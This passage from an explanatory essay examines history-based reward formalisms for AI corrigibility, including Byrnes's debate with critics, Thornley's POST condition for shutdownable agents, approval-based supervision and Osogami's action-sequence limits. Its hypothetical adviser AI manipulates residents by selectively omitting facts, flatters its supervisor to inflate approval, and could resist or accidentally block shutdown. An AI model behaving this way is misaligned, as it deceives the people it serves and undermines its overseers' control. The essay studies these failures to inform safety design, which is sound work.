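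*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking that Markov rewards can't produce but reward machines can. A reward machine keeps a small memory of earlier events, such as whether the mains have come up yet. Temporal logic, a language for conditions like "the mains come up at some point", can also produce this ranking. But when nothing is random, a formula in this logic only sorts policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't rank deceiving 400 residents below deceiving one.

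Scores that can depend on anything in the past are also hard to learn. Abel and colleagues doubt that such scores are a reasonable target, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Two choices in each of thirty conversations already produce more than a billion possible histories.

### A score for every behaviour

The more freedom we have in writing scores, the less we learn from knowing that an AI maximises one. Byrnes cites an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour is optimal under some score on histories. One such score gives 1 to every history in which the AI acts exactly as it did and 0 to the rest. A robot that only wiggles its arm maximises a score like this, and so does an adviser that frightens farmers.

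Byrnes takes this to show that an argument for treating capable AIs as utility maximisers doesn't exclude corrigible ones. But this shows only that a suitable score exists. A critic who commented on several of Byrnes's posts suspected that the score would be quite complicated if anyone wrote it down, and that an AI would be unlikely to learn it.

Another commenter pointed out that earlier research on shutdown had already scored histories. One paper defined utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which made up the complete history in its model. Byrnes had thought this research was looking for a utility function over future states, and he corrected his post. He also noted that one of the earlier methods, Armstrong's "indifference", would produce an AI that didn't repair its own broken off-switch. Scoring histories instead of states had therefore not been enough to solve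 the problem.

The critic asked Byrnes to express "the humans remain in control" mathematically, at least for a toy world. The critic expected that any formula combining success at a task with human control would give high scores to some plans that nobody wanted, and that an AI optimising hard enough to do something important would find them.

For example, the AI could leave people with the off-switch and a vote on everything, but choose what they hear so carefully that they never object. If this plan gets 0.95 for both paperclips and control, its average is 0.95, compared with 0.7 for the factory under human orders. The plan satisfies the words "remain in control" if control means that nobody stops you from doing what you decide to do.

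Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise vague learned concepts like going to a football game, although human brains plainly use them. He said he meant his post only to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it himself. That is a fair reply to the claim that the approach is impossible, but it doesn't help a designer who has to know whether the AI's concept of control would exclude the plan with the carefully chosen news.

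### Did Yudkowsky mean future states only?

Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expected superintelligent AI to care about future states to some extent, but thought it could care about other things too. By contrast, he thought Yudkowsky seemed to expect, as a strong default, AIs that cared only about future states.

He supported this with Yudkowsky's argument that an agent without consistent preferences will visibly harm itself by its own standards. But an observer can see this harm only by assuming something about what the agent wants, as the pizza customer example shows.

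A commenter called this a straw man because none of the texts Byrnes had linked to said that AIs would care only about the future. Yudkowsky usually stated or clearly implied what the agent in each example wanted. He had even discussed people who value feeling certain while they make a decision, and said there was nothing mathematically improper about this. Byrnes's earlier critic also argued that Yudkowsky's utility functions had always covered how the whole world unfolds.

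Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but he added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky, and changed the question to why *someone* might expect an AI to care only about future states. He and the first commenter agreed that advanced AIs could have mixed preferences. What Yudkowsky meant therefore matters less than whether a very capable AI would keep its preferences about how things happen.

The commenter worried that an AI that objects only to committing murder *itself* could build another AI that doesn't object to murder. An AI that wants more people to be alive, by contrast, will want any AI it builds to have the same goal. The commenter compared the first AI to someone who hates picking up insects but is happy to build a robot to do it.

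Byrnes answered that some preferences about the course of events don't mention the AI at all. If an AI wants him to have power eventually, it might lock him up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. An AI that wants him to have power *continuously* can't do that, and it has a reason to build successors that won't do it either.

Another participant thought the comparison with insects was unfair to values such as honesty and loyalty, since people who sincerely hold them don't look for loopholes. The first commenter agreed that such values could be stable, but said nobody knows how to give an AI a robust enough version of them.

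### Lives of equal length

Perhaps designers could use some feature of a history that is easier to define than control. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses the history's length. He notes that what counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. For example, an AI resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not by satisfying them. He looks for a condition simple enough to train into an AI without settling such questions.

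Thornley's condition is called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent prefers some histories to others of the same length, but it never has a preference between two histories in which it is shut down at different times. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

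An agent can lack a preference between two things, in this sense, without valuing them equally. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you like mint better with the chips. A POST agent never prefers one history to another of a different length, however much either one is improved.

Thornley then shows that, with three further conditions, POST implies that such an agent has preferences between two uncertain prospects only if both give some probability to exactly the same lengths. He adds that a competent agent won't give anything up to influence a choice it doesn't care about. For example, if you don't care which flavour of ice cream you get, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias the wheel that picks one. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely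 than another, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*.

His main theorem needs some more conditions. Among histories of any one length, the agent must have ordinary expected-utility preferences. Its utilities for different lengths need a common scale, and its preferences must be transitive and treat mixtures of prospects consistently. Take two prospects X and Y that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. The agent will then choose X whenever

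Σ_i u_i(X_i) > Σ_i u_i(Y_i)

where X_i is what X offers if the history has length i, and u_i is the agent's utility function for that length. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Ordinary expected total | Sum in the theorem |
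|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |

The POST agent allows the shutdown, which an ordinary maximiser would resist. The POST agent can still make investments. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 later, and it might be shut down before the later payment. It adds what the user would get if it is shut down early to what the user would get if it isn't. Taking the money now totals $2 and waiting totals $3, so it waits.

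Thornley also proves that the agent never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for each possible length and better for at least one. The proof assumes Neutrality and that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one. He expects the condition on resisting to hold almost always, because resisting uses up time and energy.

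There are exceptions. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. Surviving after resisting might also be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later. In that case, by the sum above, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence. In his example, resisting with few resources raises the sum to 11, but raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

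He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to satisfy POST, and he reports that the method worked well. He proposes it as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to align an AI and to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

The condition doesn't protect the residents from the adviser's persuasion. The honest year and the manipulative year are equally long, so a POST adviser may prefer either one. If it wants the reservoir, it will still play on people's fears. It wouldn't spend resources on manipulating the council into keeping it switched on. But residents who dread a drought might insist on keeping the adviser running, and it would have blocked its shutdown by accident, like the agent with the factory.

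### Approval before each act

The council could instead have a supervisor judge each message before the adviser sends it. If h_t is the history so far and a is a proposed message, then

score(a) = approval(h_t, a)

and the adviser sends the message with the highest score. The reservoir earns it nothing, and neither does anything the residents come to feel. The adviser therefore has no reason to frighten them unless the supervisor approves of frightening messages.

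This works only if the adviser chooses each message for that message's approval alone. Suppose ten honest messages would each get a rating of 7, for a total of 70. The adviser could start with a message that flatters the supervisor and gets only 5, but puts her in such a good mood that she gives each of the next nine messages a 9. The total would then be 86, so an adviser that maximised its total approval would flatter her.

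Even with that incentive removed, the supervisor can only judge by what she knows. If she has never heard of the leaking mains, she won't notice that the adviser isn't mentioning them. She might also approve a sympathetic message about the farmer's lost herd, because there is nothing wrong with sending one such message. She would object to the thirtieth only if she had read the previous twenty-nine. If the adviser sends thirty messages to each of 400 residents, the supervisor has 12,000 to read. Another AI could read them for her, but she would have to tell it what to look for.

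### Limits on sequences of actions

Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that governments should regulate AI agents based on their sequences of actions, because acts that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Existing rules often rely on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But agents now get much of their ability from computation they do while running, which a training threshold doesn't cover.

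Osogami rejects impact penalties for this purpose because they require someone to observe the state of the world. Nobody can observe all of it, and nobody knows which features would warn of an irreversible catastrophe. An agent's actions are much easier to observe because its developers decide which actions it can take, such as searching the web or writing a document, and can record each one.

Developers can leave out obviously harmful actions, so Osogami worries mainly about thousands or millions of actions chosen to work together. In the simplest version of the proposal, once regulators have evidence that any sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk, they allow agents to take T in a row. For example, such evidence for sequences of 1,000 actions would raise the limit to 1,001. After a person intervenes, a new sequence can begin. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its task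 can consult someone and continue under careful supervision.

When several agents work together, the rule would apply to the whole network of their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance, and leaves open what should count as a single action. He says a limit on length is neither new nor sufficient, but he intends it to slow the spread of autonomous agents so that people have time to correct mistakes.

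The proposal depends on whether we can safely ignore the starting state. In theory, you need both the starting state and the actions to work out the probabilities of what follows. Osogami points out that in some systems the starting state stops mattering after enough time, but concedes that the real world generally isn't like this.

The starting state matters a great deal for the adviser. Six true facts in favour of the reservoir are useful to a resident who already knows about the mains but misleading to one who doesn't. A story about dead cattle may inform the shopkeeper but torment the farmer. In each example, the adviser's action is the same for both people, so a rule based only on actions must give both cases the same score.

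Length is a poor guide to manipulation, since an honest conversation can take as many messages as a dishonest one. The limit might not even apply to conversations, because if a resident's reply counts as a human intervention, a new sequence starts after every message.

### What is wrong with history B?

A score on histories can rank the town's honest year, A, above its manipulative year, B, but for every such score there is another, just as good mathematically, that ranks B above A. To choose between them, the council has to say what is wrong with B.

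Suppose the adviser in B was careful never to say anything false. The council could consider several things to count:

| What the council counts | History A | History B | How an adviser could still mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | none | none | By doing exactly what it did in B |
| Ways of saving water that residents heard about | two | one | Mention the mains once, in passing |
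| Messages about drought | some | many | Send fewer but more frightening ones |
| Whether residents could vote either way | yes | yes | By doing exactly what it did in B |
| Whether residents heard everything relevant | yes | no | Bury the mains among a hundred other relevant facts |

The last test probably comes closest to what most people would say is wrong with B. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and how clearly the adviser must present them.

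Byrnes's phrase has the same difficulty. "The residents remain in control" is true of B if control means having a vote that counts, but false if control also requires knowing the main options before voting. If the council adopts the first meaning, A and B get the same mark for control, even if the score takes account of every word the adviser wrote.
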